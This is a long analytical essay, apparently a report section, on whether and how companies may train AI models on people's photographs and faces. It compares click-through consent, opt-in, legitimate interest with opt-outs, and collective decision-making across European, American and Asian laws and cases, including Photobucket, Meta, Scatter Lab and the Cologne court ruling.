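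These are allegations, and the comparison with celebrities is weaker than it looks, because negotiating with five actors is very different from finding the millions of speakers whom the plaintiffs say Meta's data contained. The complaint also alleges that Meta withheld an AI voice-translation feature only in Illinois and Texas, because of those states' laws. If so, strict consent rules may sometimes lead companies to avoid a state's residents rather than ask for their consent.

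### American laws that exclude general terms

Several other states have dealt with click-through consent directly. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the Colorado Privacy Act, the Connecticut Data Privacy Act and Washington's My Health My Data Act all define consent in terms close to the European ones. All four also provide that accepting a general document that mixes a description of data processing with unrelated information does not count as consent.

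| Law | What a user can accept without consenting | Where consent matters for faces |
|---|---|---|
| California | "general or broad terms of use, or similar document" | Mainly if a company wants to sell or share the data of someone who has opted out, or of a child under 16 |
| Colorado | "general or broad terms of use or similar document" | Before processing sensitive data, which includes biometric data |
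| Connecticut | "general or broad terms of use or similar document" | Before processing sensitive data, which includes biometric data |
| Washington | "general or broad terms of use agreement" | Before collecting health data, which includes biometric data, beyond what the requested service needs |

The four laws define consent in almost the same way, but the definition matters less in California, where the law relies mostly on a right to opt out and a company often doesn't need consent. It matters more for face templates in the other three states, because their laws require consent before a company processes the templates for many purposes. None of the four laws prevents a company from obtaining consent with a click on a separate notice about training.

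### India, South Korea and China

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and limits it to the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for access to a patient's phone contacts. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app can provide telemedicine without them. A photo service would therefore have to present training as a separate purpose, since storage does not require it. But the Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, which could exclude many self-portraits. The government's 2025 rules scheduled the consent provisions to take effect in May 2027.

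South Korea's privacy regulator has applied similar principles to a company that had already trained its model. Scatter Lab ran apps that analysed people's KakaoTalk messages, including one that offered insights into their romantic relationships. It used the messages of about 600,000 people to develop a chatbot called Lee Luda. The company treated logging in as agreement to a privacy policy that mentioned "new service development". In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission decided that this was not consent to train a chatbot, because users could not reasonably have expected that use. The regulator imposed penalties of about 103 million won, then roughly $93,000.

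The Scatter Lab case closely parallels the photo service. Users handed over private material for one service, a vague phrase in the Terms covered future products, and logging in served as agreement. The case concerned text, but the regulator's reasoning doesn't seem to depend on that.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to obtain consent for personal information in training data, unless another law provides a different basis. China's Personal Information Protection Law classifies biometric information as sensitive, and a company that relies on consent to process it needs separate consent. However, China's 2025 measures on facial recognition exempt use of the technology for research and algorithm training. Developers still have to follow the general privacy law, but the exemption suggests that Chinese regulators did not want the newer, more detailed rules to slow training.

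### Testing a real clause

Photobucket's email of July 2024 was unusually frank, which makes it a useful test of whether a company's wording and procedure could produce valid consent. The company claimed a right to sell users' public pictures to third parties, who could extract facial measurements for "artificial intelligence and machine learning training and the subsequent uses derived therefrom". It claimed this right only as far as the law of the user's region allowed, so it could say that it asked for nothing unlawful. Photobucket says it never pursued the plan.

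Suppose first that Ruth lives in Dublin. She could refuse only by losing her account and all her pictures, and Photobucket did not need to sell anything to store them. That makes it very hard to call her consent freely given. The test under European law is whether she can refuse and stay, so it would not be enough for Photobucket to answer that she had 45 days to download everything and leave.

The request was not specific either. By leaving her pictures where they were, Ruth would have accepted new terms of use, a new privacy policy and a biometric policy all at once. The words "subsequent uses" could cover almost anything a buyer later did with a model.

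The email does better at informing Ruth. It included the sale of pictures and the measurement of faces in a short list of highlights, where a reader could find them, and many companies would have been vaguer. But it did not identify the buyers, explain what they would build or give a time limit. A regulator and a court might disagree about how much of this Ruth needed to know.

Ruth's consent clearly fails the requirement to be unambiguous. She would have "agreed" by doing nothing, and the regulation's preamble, which the Court quoted in *Planet49*, expressly rules out silence and inactivity. Doing nothing would also not be explicit consent under Article 9. Photobucket let users opt out of future sales later, but the consent still fails on withdrawal because deleting an account is much harder than leaving it alone.

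If Ruth lived in Chicago, Illinois's rules on biometric consent would apply. The email arguably told her in writing that someone would collect biometric information. It gave an open-ended purpose but didn't say how long the information would be kept or used. She signed nothing, on paper or on screen, so there was no written release. If Photobucket itself had held face templates and sold them, her permission would not have made the sale legal, because the law bans companies from profiting from the templates they hold.

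Photobucket could reasonably reply to some of this that it planned to sell photographs, which BIPA does not treat as biometric identifiers, and that the buyers would have measured the faces. On that reading, the buyers needed the releases and would have had to contact people they had never dealt with to get them. It is difficult to see how a click on Photobucket's site could have removed that need.

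Tom fares worse in both cities, since he had no account and Photobucket had no reason to send him the email.

### Another unread box

The main objection to a separate request is that people will tick the box to get rid of it, as they do with every other request, and so give click-through consent with an extra click. Europe's experience with cookies makes this a serious worry. The law behind *Planet49* requires an active choice, and companies responded with banners. KIberblick notes that the position EU governments adopted in October 2026 aims, among other things, to reduce the number of banners. Ben-Shahar's doubts about the opportunity to read would also apply to a training notice that ran to several pages.

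Supporters can answer that under opt-in consent, inattention no longer counts as agreement, as it supposedly does when a user ignores a clause in the Terms. A user who ignores an unticked box has not agreed to anything, so a company that wants her pictures has a reason to make the request noticeable and easy to understand.

A consent request can also be short. Too Long Didn't Read reproduces a Photobucket policy under which the pop-up for the face-sorting feature has to cover only four points: where face detection happens, where the data stays, whether Photobucket receives it, and what the feature is for. The pop-up appears when a user turns the feature on, so she already has some idea what it is about. Even someone who skims it would know what she was agreeing to. A request to train AI on personal data is harder to write, because the user gets nothing obvious in return and the consequences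 are less certain, but it could explain the main points at similar length.

This reply works less well for people who tick every box than for people who ignore them. The four American definitions exclude agreement obtained through manipulative design, which would include a bright "Yes" beside a nearly invisible "No", but they can do little about a user who agrees because they are tired of being asked. Supporters of opt-in consent therefore have a reason to want fewer requests, and to save them for uses as unexpected and hard to reverse as training on someone's face.

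## The case for training without consent, with a right to object

A company could also train on Ruth's photographs without asking her. People who defend this think training is acceptable if it is useful, does little harm to the people whose data it uses, and leaves out anyone who objects. The company doesn't have to treat Ruth's silence as agreement, because it isn't relying on her consent.

### Why a company might not need to ask

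The developer of an image generator wants a model that reflects how people look in general. It has no particular interest in Tom, and the model would usually work just as well without his picture. Millions of people may use the model. Defenders see training on his photograph as closer to compiling statistics than to publishing it.

If Ruth's pictures make almost no difference, a company loses almost nothing by leaving them out, so it has little excuse for making it hard to object. The argument also applies only to one person at a time. Taken together, the pictures matter a great deal, or the company wouldn't want them.

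Defenders also worry that asking for consent would leave some groups underrepresented in the data. An image generator trained on few older faces, for example, will probably draw them badly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a photo service has a million users, a tenth of them over 70. If 20 per cent of younger users opt in but only 5 per cent of older ones do, the data would come from 180,000 younger people and 5,000 older ones, and older people's share would fall from 10 per cent to under 3. If the service instead offers an opt-out, and a tenth of younger users and a fifth of older users take it, older people would still make up 9 per cent, and the service would have data from nearly five times as many people.

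*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes a related argument. It says the interests of users and developers are "structurally aligned" where training reduces bias or improves linguistic and cultural diversity. That may be so, but a developer can also correct a skewed sample by recruiting and paying the people it lacks, so skew only sometimes justifies training without consent.

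Perhaps a better argument is that a company can face less scrutiny when it relies on consent. Once Ruth has clicked, disputes tend to be about the button and the wording beside it. A company that trains without consent has to justify the training itself, at least in Europe, and a regulator can reject its justification.

### The three-step test

In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how legitimate interest applies to AI models. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, no legal ground in the GDPR ranks above another, so consent is not the default. But a company that relies on legitimate interest must pass a three-step test.

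The company needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives the example of developing a chatbot to assist users. An image generator that a photo service is about to build would probably qualify too, but "future AI uses" is probably too vague.

The training must also be necessary for that purpose, meaning that a less intrusive method would not work as well. If a company could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. For example, a photo service that wants to sort landscapes would struggle to show that it needs to train on faces.

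Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the company's interest. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is, how its use could affect people, and whether those people could reasonably have expected it. Under the opinion, a mention of training in a privacy policy does not by itself show that people expected their data to be used that way.

A company that seems likely to fail the balancing test can try to pass it by adding safeguards beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB's examples include waiting between collecting data and training on it, deleting data on request even when the law doesn't require it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start.

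The last of these, an unconditional opt-out, is more generous than the ordinary right to object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, Ruth has to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that override hers. With an unconditional opt-out, she fills in a form and doesn't have to give a reason. The case for training without consent is much stronger when people can object this way.

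The timing of an objection also matters. The EDPB would treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting people's data out of it is insignificant, and it does not assume that every model meets this test. But if a company trained a model unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Regulators could still act against the training, but Ruth would have gained little by objecting after it.

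### Meta's pause and restart

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish regulator that it planned to train its language model on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. In June it told users that training would start on the 26th. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. The Irish regulator raised concerns, and Andrews's *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar* reports that the British regulator did too. Meta paused the plan before training began.

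Meta revised its plan after the opinion and announced on 14 April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May. The training data would include profile pictures, photographs and videos that users had made public, as well as people's conversations with Meta's AI. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta had made at regulators' prompting. Meta had made the objection form easier to use and available inside the apps, given users longer notice, and updated its measures for de-identifying data and filtering the model's output. Users could also keep their posts out of training by making them private.

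The regulator did not forbid the plan, but it required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working. It handled LinkedIn in a similar way. LinkedIn gave notice in March 2025 that it would train on European members' data from November, and the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes the regulator's concerns and recommendations. The regulator went further with X and opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' data for training, as the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records.

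### The Cologne ruling

The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta before training began. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it argued that Meta had no proper legal basis. The organisation said Meta could have used anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI, and doubted that the safeguards would work in practice.

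The court refused on 23 May 2025. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges made only a summary assessment, and Meta had to show only that its factual claims were probably true.

The judges accepted Meta's stated purpose of offering an assistant adapted to regional customs. On necessity, they saw no sufficiently reliable alternative to real users' posts, and declined to set a standard that no developer could meet. On balance, they noted that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them. Users had about six weeks to object, through a form the court considered simple. The judges also gave weight to the EU's ambition, declared in its AI Act, to lead the world in trustworthy AI, though that is an odd reason to favor a particular American company.

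The court found that users had reason to expect training only for material they posted from 26 June 2024, the date in Meta's first announcement. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who gave evidence, saw a fundamental difference between improving an existing service and building a separate model for anyone to use. The court still let Meta use older posts, because users could object.

This reasoning doesn't work for Tom, as the judges recognized. If Ruth posted his picture publicly, only she could make it private or object to its use. Pages run by schools, nurseries and companies had no objection form, and adults post pictures of other people's children. The court nonetheless judged the effect on such people too slight to outweigh Meta's interest. It relied on Meta's other safeguards and on the low chance that the model would reproduce unchanged information that occurred only once in a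 huge dataset.

The hardest part of the case concerned sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9's ban also covers such data, and legitimate interest is not among the exceptions. The Court of Justice of the European Union had held that a single sensitive item brings a whole mixed dataset under the ban if the company collects the set as a whole and cannot separate the items. The Cologne judges agreed that Meta's data would contain sensitive items. They applied the "manifestly made public" exception to what users had posted about themselves, but not to what they had posted about others.

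For those other people, the court drew on a 2019 ruling that the ban applies to a search engine only once the person concerned has asked for removal. The court held that training works similarly if the developer isn't looking for sensitive data, so Tom would have to "activate" the ban with a request. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, nobody in the EU could train generative AI on large amounts of data, and legislators who wanted Europe to lead in AI cannot have intended that.

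The analogy is strained because a search engine can remove a link when someone complains, while the court itself acknowledged that data could be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. To object, Tom would also have to know that the picture was in the training data. The judges left open whether to refer the point to the Court of Justice if the case went to full proceedings.

The ruling is final for the urgent application, but both sides can still bring main proceedings, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. Hamburg's commissioner had also started urgent proceedings to block training on Germans' data for at least three months, but dropped them after the court ruled. noyb had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter that May, arguing that Meta should ask for opt-in consent and that rival developers had built competitive models without a social network's data. The argument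 about rivals is a serious challenge on necessity, though it applies less well to a model that has to reflect how people in Cologne write.

### Brazil's suspension

Brazil's data protection authority acted more forcefully at first, ordering Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop training on Brazilians' personal data immediately or be fined 50,000 reais for each day of delay. Brazilian law also recognises legitimate interest, but the authority saw signs that Meta was wrongly relying on it for sensitive data. It also saw signs that Meta had told users too little, had made objecting needlessly difficult and was using children's data without proper safeguards.

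The authority lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and exclude under-18s' data for the time being. Brazil therefore differed from Europe mostly in method. It used an order where Ireland used correspondence, and both ended with better notices and an easier form.

### Laws that permit training outright

Texas has gone further by removing much of AI training from its biometric law. That law normally requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures a biometric identifier, such as a record of face geometry, for a commercial purpose. *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, exempts processing, storing and training on these identifiers to develop AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys a system to identify a specific individual.

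The Texas exemption has no balancing test and gives nobody a right to object. A developer could compute a template of Tom's face while building an image generator and owe him nothing under the biometric law. If it later used the template for another commercial purpose that the law does not exempt, the rules on storing and destroying biometric identifiers would apply, along with penalties.

Under the Texas Act, the presence of someone's picture online does not by itself show that she was informed and consented, unless she made it public herself. Ruth's public self-portrait might therefore count as her consent, even to a face-recognition company, although a holiday snapshot is weak evidence that she agreed to that. Her picture of Tom could not count as his consent, so the Act protects him better than her on this point.

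Japan's privacy regulator set out a plan in January 2026 to relax consent rules for data that companies use only to produce statistics, which can include AI development. Under the same plan, companies would have to tell people about their use of face templates, and people would have a stronger right to stop it. The plan fits the argument from general patterns quite well, since it would make it easier to use data in bulk while restricting uses that single someone out.

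The GDPR amendment that EU governments are seeking is part of the Digital Omnibus package. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the European Commission's version kept the necessity and balancing tests and added an unconditional right to object. It would also have allowed some use of sensitive data that developers could not feasibly remove.

Member governments have changed their position on the new article more than once. In April 2026 they opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September they had moved the idea into a recital, which explains the law but is not binding, and industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this would not give businesses the certainty they needed. On 21 October governments adopted a position that restored the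 article, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Critics and supporters describe the restored article very differently. KIberblick reports that it relies on Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation" and says that AI companies' profits would typically prevail over users' rights. If the test still applies in full, noyb is too pessimistic. But noyb also says that the governments' text refers only to the existing right to object under Article 21. If that is right, the governments have dropped the safeguard that made the Commission's proposal easiest to defend.

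According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its own position around February 2027, and its factions were still far apart in October.

### An opt-out that few people see

An opt-out protects only people who find and use it. Suppose 30 per cent of a network's ten million users would object if they understood the plan, but a third of those notice the message and complete the form. The company then trains on the data of 20 per cent of its users, or two million people, against their wishes, while reporting that 10 per cent objected.

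Defenders can reply that silence is not consent under the GDPR. Ísland.is, Iceland's public information website, told Facebook and Instagram users that the processing would be "deemed approved" if they did not object, but legally a user who ignored the message had approved nothing. The training has to be justified on grounds other than consent, and the opt-out is only one of several safeguards. This is correct, so an opt-out should count for less in the balance the fewer people know about it. The Cologne court thought Meta's opt-out would probably be effective, but this was a prediction, made four days before training began.

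According to the same Icelandic notice, content might become part of training data and be impossible to remove. Meta told the court that it would leave such data out of later training runs, so that the data's influence would fade. This would help someone who discovers the form a year late, but only a little.

Many companies offer an opt-out without any balancing test. *Opt-out or consent?* (Olivato, 2024) describes a tendency among the largest technology companies to get training data through opt-outs in their terms instead of through consent. Where no law also requires the company to justify the training, users' only protection is a setting that most of them may never open.

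### Faces and likenesses

The balance is harder to strike for faces because the safeguards work better for text. A program can remove a name or a card number from a post and leave a useful sentence, but a photograph of Tom with his face removed is of little use for training a model to draw faces.

The harm is also different if the finished model can produce likenesses. Meta's plans included generating images, yet the Cologne court left harms from the model's later use, such as disinformation and manipulation, almost entirely out of its balance. It considered them too hard to foresee and thought people could pursue them separately. The EDPB says regulators should consider the likely consequences of a model's use, and whether the company has taken steps to limit deepfakes. That approach seems sounder for a model that generates realistic faces, because by 2025 it was easy to predict that people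 would use one to make fake pictures of real people.

An objection gives Tom only partial protection against this. It helps if the model would otherwise have memorised his picture, but that is unlikely for a photograph that occurs only once in the training data. Someone who wants a fake picture of Tom can also upload a real one and ask the generator to alter it. The generator learned to do this from millions of other faces, so it would do it about equally well if Tom had objected. In that case, a limit on what the generator will produce would protect him.

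Legitimate interest is therefore most convincing for a company that trains on pictures people posted of themselves, after a warning they were likely to see, and that blocks realistic likenesses of people who haven't agreed to them. It is much weaker for a generator that will put anyone's face into any scene. In Europe, it is not enough for a system meant to recognise Tom, because Article 9 would also require an exception.

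## The case that no individual's consent can settle the matter

Clicking to agree, opting in and objecting all leave the decision to each individual. Some critics, most of them law professors, think this is the mistake. They argue that however well a company designs its request, people cannot meaningfully consent to complicated uses of their data, and even perfect consent from one person would leave out everyone else the training affects.

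Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, reports that privacy scholars are abandoning the notice-and-consent model "in droves". Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, describe a wider pattern in which American law has come to rely more on consent even as doubts have grown about whether it works.

### Solove's "murky consent"

The philosopher Heidi Hurd called consent "moral magic" because it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) worries that companies get this benefit when nobody has really agreed to anything. He dismisses the usual American practice, in which a company posts a notice and treats silence as agreement, because inaction "signifies nothing". He considers opt-in consent better but still inadequate.

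One reason is that a short notice leaves out what people need to know to judge the risk, while a full one is too long and difficult. The risk also depends on what companies will later do with the data, which nobody knows when the user clicks. And each person deals with thousands of organisations, so the more often the law makes organisations ask for consent, the less thought people can give to each request. Solove writes, in a book excerpt on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that after 25 years of studying privacy he still doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices about his own. To assess one company properly, he would have to question its engineers and read its impact assessments, then do the same for all the others.

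Solove also thinks opt-in can make matters worse. A company that relies on silence knows its position is weak and may be careful, whereas one with a million recorded clicks may feel entitled to do more. He gives cookie banners as an example. This is a conjecture about how companies behave, and there are counterexamples. Photobucket, for instance, was not cautious when its 2024 email counted silence as agreement.

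Solove still wants to keep consent, because some people are happy to trade their data for a free service and a government that decided every permissible use would have to micromanage. He proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", meaning that it gives the company only a weak licence that the user can revoke. The company would have to ask in a way that suits the risk, with opt-in for riskier uses and deliberate delays for the riskiest. It would not be allowed to defeat people's reasonable expectations, put its own interests ahead of theirs, or expose them or society to unreasonable risk. Solove points out that the law already draws lines like this, since shoppers can choose unhealthy food but cannot consent to buying tainted food.

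Solove gives AI training as one example. Under many privacy laws, a company that wants to train on data it already holds can add a sentence to its privacy notice or show users a disclosure they must accept. Solove expects that many would accept. In his view, murky consent would not cover training that users could not reasonably have expected, whether the company used an opt-out or an opt-in. The company would then have to obtain real consent, which he thinks would be quite difficult, or find some other legal ground.

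Solove judges expectations by prevailing norms and practices, so the rule about expectations, like Llewellyn's test, would weaken as training became common. The duties of loyalty and reasonable risk wouldn't weaken in that way, and they would probably have to provide most of the protection. A storage company would find it hard to argue that selling Ruth's pictures for facial measurement puts her interests first.

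Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, think critics like Solove give up on consent too early. They propose "demonstrably informed consent", under which a company would need reliable evidence that a person understood the important terms. Companies already check understanding in online ethics training, and they take preliminary experiments to suggest that the same methods could work for consent. Before training on Ruth's self-portraits, a photo service could use two questions to check that she knows what it will do with them and whether deleting them later would undo the training. This seems a good answer to Solove when the decision is important and rare. But a quiz on every website would be too burdensome, and Ruth's understanding of the terms would not give her the authority to consent to the use of Tom's face.

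### Rare choices and loyal companies

Richards and Hartzog's *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019) distinguishes unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent. Ruth's consent is unwitting if she never learns about the training clause. A user who would lose all her pictures by refusing is at least close to coerced, and a young child lacks the capacity to consent.

They think consent is most reliable when people rarely have to choose, can vividly imagine the possible harm, and have a reason to take the choice seriously. Surgery usually meets all three conditions. A single, separate request about face training could meet the first, but it meets the other two poorly. Ruth can easily imagine a fake picture of Tom, but her picnic photograph would contribute almost nothing to it, so she has little incentive to think hard about her answer.

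As an alternative, Richards and Hartzog propose rules that would make companies worthy of trust. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes that those entrusted with people's data be required to be loyal to them. An obvious objection is that loyalty is vague, since it could mean obeying users or acting in their best interests. Richards and Hartzog try to answer it with a theory of loyalty based on the risk that companies will exploit the relationship. For a photo service, the duty would presumably distinguish, as Llewellyn's test does, between a tool that sorts Ruth's pictures for her and a generator for other customers.

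But Tom never entrusted this company with anything. A duty owed only to people who trust a company would leave him out, unless the law extended it to everyone whose data the company holds. Solove would extend it that far by imposing it on organisations that process data about a person, whether or not she is their customer.

### Bietti on what consent cannot change

In an example from Bietti's *Consent as a Free Pass* (2020), Bill, a schoolboy, hands his snack to John, who has bullied him for years. Bill was free to refuse, so in some sense he consented, but given their history, his consent hardly makes it fair for John to take the snack. Bietti thinks ticking a box on a large platform is more like this than like two friends sharing food.

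On her account, consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable only if the right is one that a person can give up, the consent does not significantly harm third parties, and the choice does not result from an objectionable imbalance of power. She argues that the large platforms do not meet these conditions, so clearer disclosure would not help.

Her point about power is weaker for photo storage than for a dominant social network. Ruth can choose a service that promises not to train on public posts, although moving ten thousand pictures is a nuisance.

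Bietti argues that people cannot give up some rights, citing a 1995 French case which held that people with dwarfism could not accept money to let nightclub customers throw them. The court thought they had no right to sell their dignity. She places protection from covert manipulation in the same category. Most of her examples concern targeted advertising and political persuasion, which are hard to extend to a program that generates harmless images, such as pictures of picnics, but easier to extend to a tool that identifies strangers in the street.

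Bietti doesn't claim that all privacy is like this. She points out that a dinner guest is welcome in the house but may not read the tax return on the table. Similarly, people who post a video publicly cannot complain that others watch it, but they can complain if the platform uses its contents to target ads at them. The same reasoning suggests that posting a self-portrait publicly gives people permission to look at it but doesn't settle whether it may be used for training.

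Where people cannot give up a right, Bietti argues that the law should restrict the intrusive practice or, ideally, ban it, even if users clicked to consent. Illinois's ban on profiting from biometric identifiers already works this way.

Her condition about third parties seems the most relevant to training. She illustrates it with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which people who used a quiz app on Facebook also gave it access to their friends' information. Facebook later set out to contact 87 million affected users, few of whom had opened the quiz.

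### What volunteers reveal about everyone else

Cambridge Analytica's data came from the friends' own profiles. In 2014, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described a subtler problem, which they called the "tyranny of the minority". When some people tell a company a fact about themselves, the company can find what else they have in common and infer the same fact about others who fit the pattern but told it nothing. Those others cannot prevent this by refusing consent, because the company learned the pattern from the volunteers.

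The American retailer Target did this with pregnancy. It learned what expectant mothers tended to buy, such as vitamins and unscented products, and sent baby-related advertisements to shoppers with similar habits. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) retells the story of a father who complained about the advertisements sent to his teenage daughter, and then found out that she was pregnant.

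Suppose a developer trains a facial recognition system entirely on willing, well-paid volunteers. The system can still compute a template from a photograph of Tom, who was not one of them. If Tom refuses to let the developer train on his picture, the system will recognise him about as well as if he had agreed.

Tom can still reasonably object to a company using his picture even if it makes no difference to what happens to him later, just as he could object to someone borrowing his coat while he was away. But a rule about who may run searches would protect him from recognition in a way that a rule about training consent would not. Barocas and Nissenbaum similarly would keep consent within rules about which uses of information suit which settings, because consent, in a line that Bietti quotes, should never have borne "the entire burden of protecting privacy".

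### Do open-ended outputs defeat consent?

Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that a person can agree to training but cannot meaningfully agree to everything a generative model might later produce. A voice actor who permits recordings for audiobooks may find that the model can generate political endorsements in his voice. An image model can combine what it has learned in practically endless ways, so no consent form could list all the pictures in which someone's features might appear. Pistilli and Trevelin therefore doubt that consent to training can be specific or informed, as the GDPR requires.

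They add that withdrawing consent means little once the model exists. They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which someone exercises control by saying yes but helps build systems that later reduce her control. For instance, synthetic versions of her might change how other people see her.

Taken literally, the argument about outputs would rule out much consent that seems perfectly good. Someone who gives an interview cannot foresee every article that will quote it, and a volunteer in a medical study doesn't know what the researchers will discover. The same problem arises with the authors' own example of good consent, Apple's HealthKit and ResearchKit, which let users decide what health data to share, with whom and for what purpose. Researchers may still learn something from the data that no user predicted, and a volunteer who withdraws cannot undo a published result.

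The argument therefore proves too much unless unforeseeable results matter only in some cases. Consent normally covers a type of use and a range of risks, and the GDPR likewise requires a company to specify its purposes, not to list every result. The purpose of a heart-rate study limits what it can produce, so it will not produce a picture of a volunteer endorsing a candidate. A general-purpose image generator has no such limit unless its developer imposes one, for example by blocking realistic likenesses of people who have not agreed to them. A developer that publishes the model's parameters can no longer guarantee that the block will stay in place. Pistilli and Trevelin's argument is therefore most convincing for models that will depict anyone doing anything, especially those whose parameters are public.

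The voice-actor example also depends on a model that can imitate one particular person. It would apply much better to a generator fine-tuned on twenty pictures of Tom than to one trained on millions of pictures, including a single picture of him.

### Everyone else in the picture

A photograph often shows several people, and under a strict opt-in rule all of them would have to agree. Suppose each person agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others. A photograph of *k* people is then fully cleared with probability:

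P = pᵏ

If 30 per cent of people agree, the company can use 30 per cent of the photographs that show one person, 9 per cent of those that show two, and 2.7 per cent of those that show three. About 79 per cent of people would have to agree before the company could use even half of the three-person photographs.

Requiring agreement from everyone pictured would change the contents of the dataset as well as its size. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs show one person, 300 show two and 200 show three. If each person independently had a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, about 182 photographs would remain, and 150 of those would show someone alone. A generator trained on them would have very few examples of group scenes such as weddings. The company could crop group pictures to the people who agreed, but this would remove information about how people stand, touch and look at each other.

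Assuming independence is unrealistic because people in the same photograph usually know each other. Friends tend to have similar attitudes, one may persuade the rest, and a parent may answer for three children at once. If everyone in a picture always made the same choice, the company could use 30 per cent of the photographs, however many people they showed. If half of the three-person groups decided together and the members of the other half decided independently, it could use about 16 per cent of the three-person photographs. But the formula overestimates the usable share when strangers appear in the background. Nobody can identify them to ask for consent, so a single passer-by makes full clearance impossible.

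Children raise a different problem. Suppose Tom's eight-year-old daughter, who is too young to consent for herself, is also at the picnic. Ruth, who clicked to agree, isn't her parent. The girl's parents can make many decisions for her, but they have that power so that they can look after her interests, and it is hard to see which of her interests the training would serve. She may also grow up to disagree with a choice that she can't reverse.

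Recording devices capture bystanders who never posed for anything. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no account with the transcription company Otter.ai, sued it in a federal court in California. He alleges that its notetaking program recorded an online meeting he attended, and that the company uses such recordings to train its AI without proper permission from participants like him. He also alleges that Otter tries to make its account holders responsible for getting that permission. Photo services do much the same with uploaders.

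Doorbell cameras and camera glasses raise the same difficulty, and their owners have less opportunity to ask the people they record. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of delivery drivers, who pass doorbell cameras all day and are too rushed to discuss privacy at each house. A driver could refuse to approach, but then he couldn't do his job. The owner's click gives only the owner's consent, and a notice on the door would just tell the driver about recording he can't avoid.

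### Asking an assembly

Kyi and colleagues would give such decisions to a "consent assembly", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that have advised governments on subjects such as abortion in Ireland and climate change in France. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then use a lottery to choose about 30 to 200 volunteers who together resemble the population. Organisers of a consent assembly might also balance the group by attitudes to privacy. Members would hear from and question companies and independent experts, then accept the proposed use of data, reject it or set conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of members support.

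One of their scenarios is very close to Photobucket's plan. A start-up offers to pay several platforms for their users' pictures to train a generative model. The platforms would share pictures only from users who had once agreed to something like "sharing data with third parties". But those users could not have predicted generative AI, some have since deleted their accounts, and many of the pictures show people whom nobody tagged. The platforms can't work out whom to ask and are nervous about the law and the press, so they request an assembly.

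In the scenario, the national data protection authority selects an assembly that includes both people who have uploaded photographs to the platforms and people who have not. It runs an additional assembly for women and racialised people, because AI systems have often harmed them. After hearing from the start-up, the platforms and outside experts, the members refuse, mainly because people gave their original consent before anyone knew about this technology. The companies could ask again about pictures that people uploaded after they knew generative AI existed.

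Kyi and colleagues invented this outcome, so it does not show what a real assembly would decide. But they do cite evidence that ordinary people can handle such questions. In one study of citizens' assemblies, three-quarters of the proposed policies won more than 90 per cent agreement. Members also have weeks to learn about a subject that Ruth considered for two seconds. And unlike any consent form, an assembly can include people in Tom's position.

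An assembly's decision may not count as consent. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, and Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that a collective decision may not reflect each person's preference or be detailed enough. They suggest that assemblies could recommend defaults for individuals to accept or change, or that legislators could one day make an assembly's decision a separate legal ground for using personal data. They expect companies to try to influence the members, so they would have a regulator or another neutral body run the process.

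The deeper objection is that a group cannot waive a claim that belongs to one of its members. Bietti made this point about data collectives several years earlier, arguing that if Facebook's users owned the company together and voted to exploit everyone's data, doing so would still wrong those who objected, and even those who agreed. An assembly with a 75 per cent threshold could approve training on faces against the wishes of a quarter of the people it represents.

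Kyi and colleagues reply that people already delegate decisions to unions and elected representatives. But workers usually choose to join a union, and constitutions limit what a parliament can do to a minority. Tom didn't choose the assembly, and he probably wouldn't be picked in the lottery for its seats. They would let individuals opt out of the assembly's decisions, which respects Tom's claim, but again he may never learn that there is anything to opt out of.

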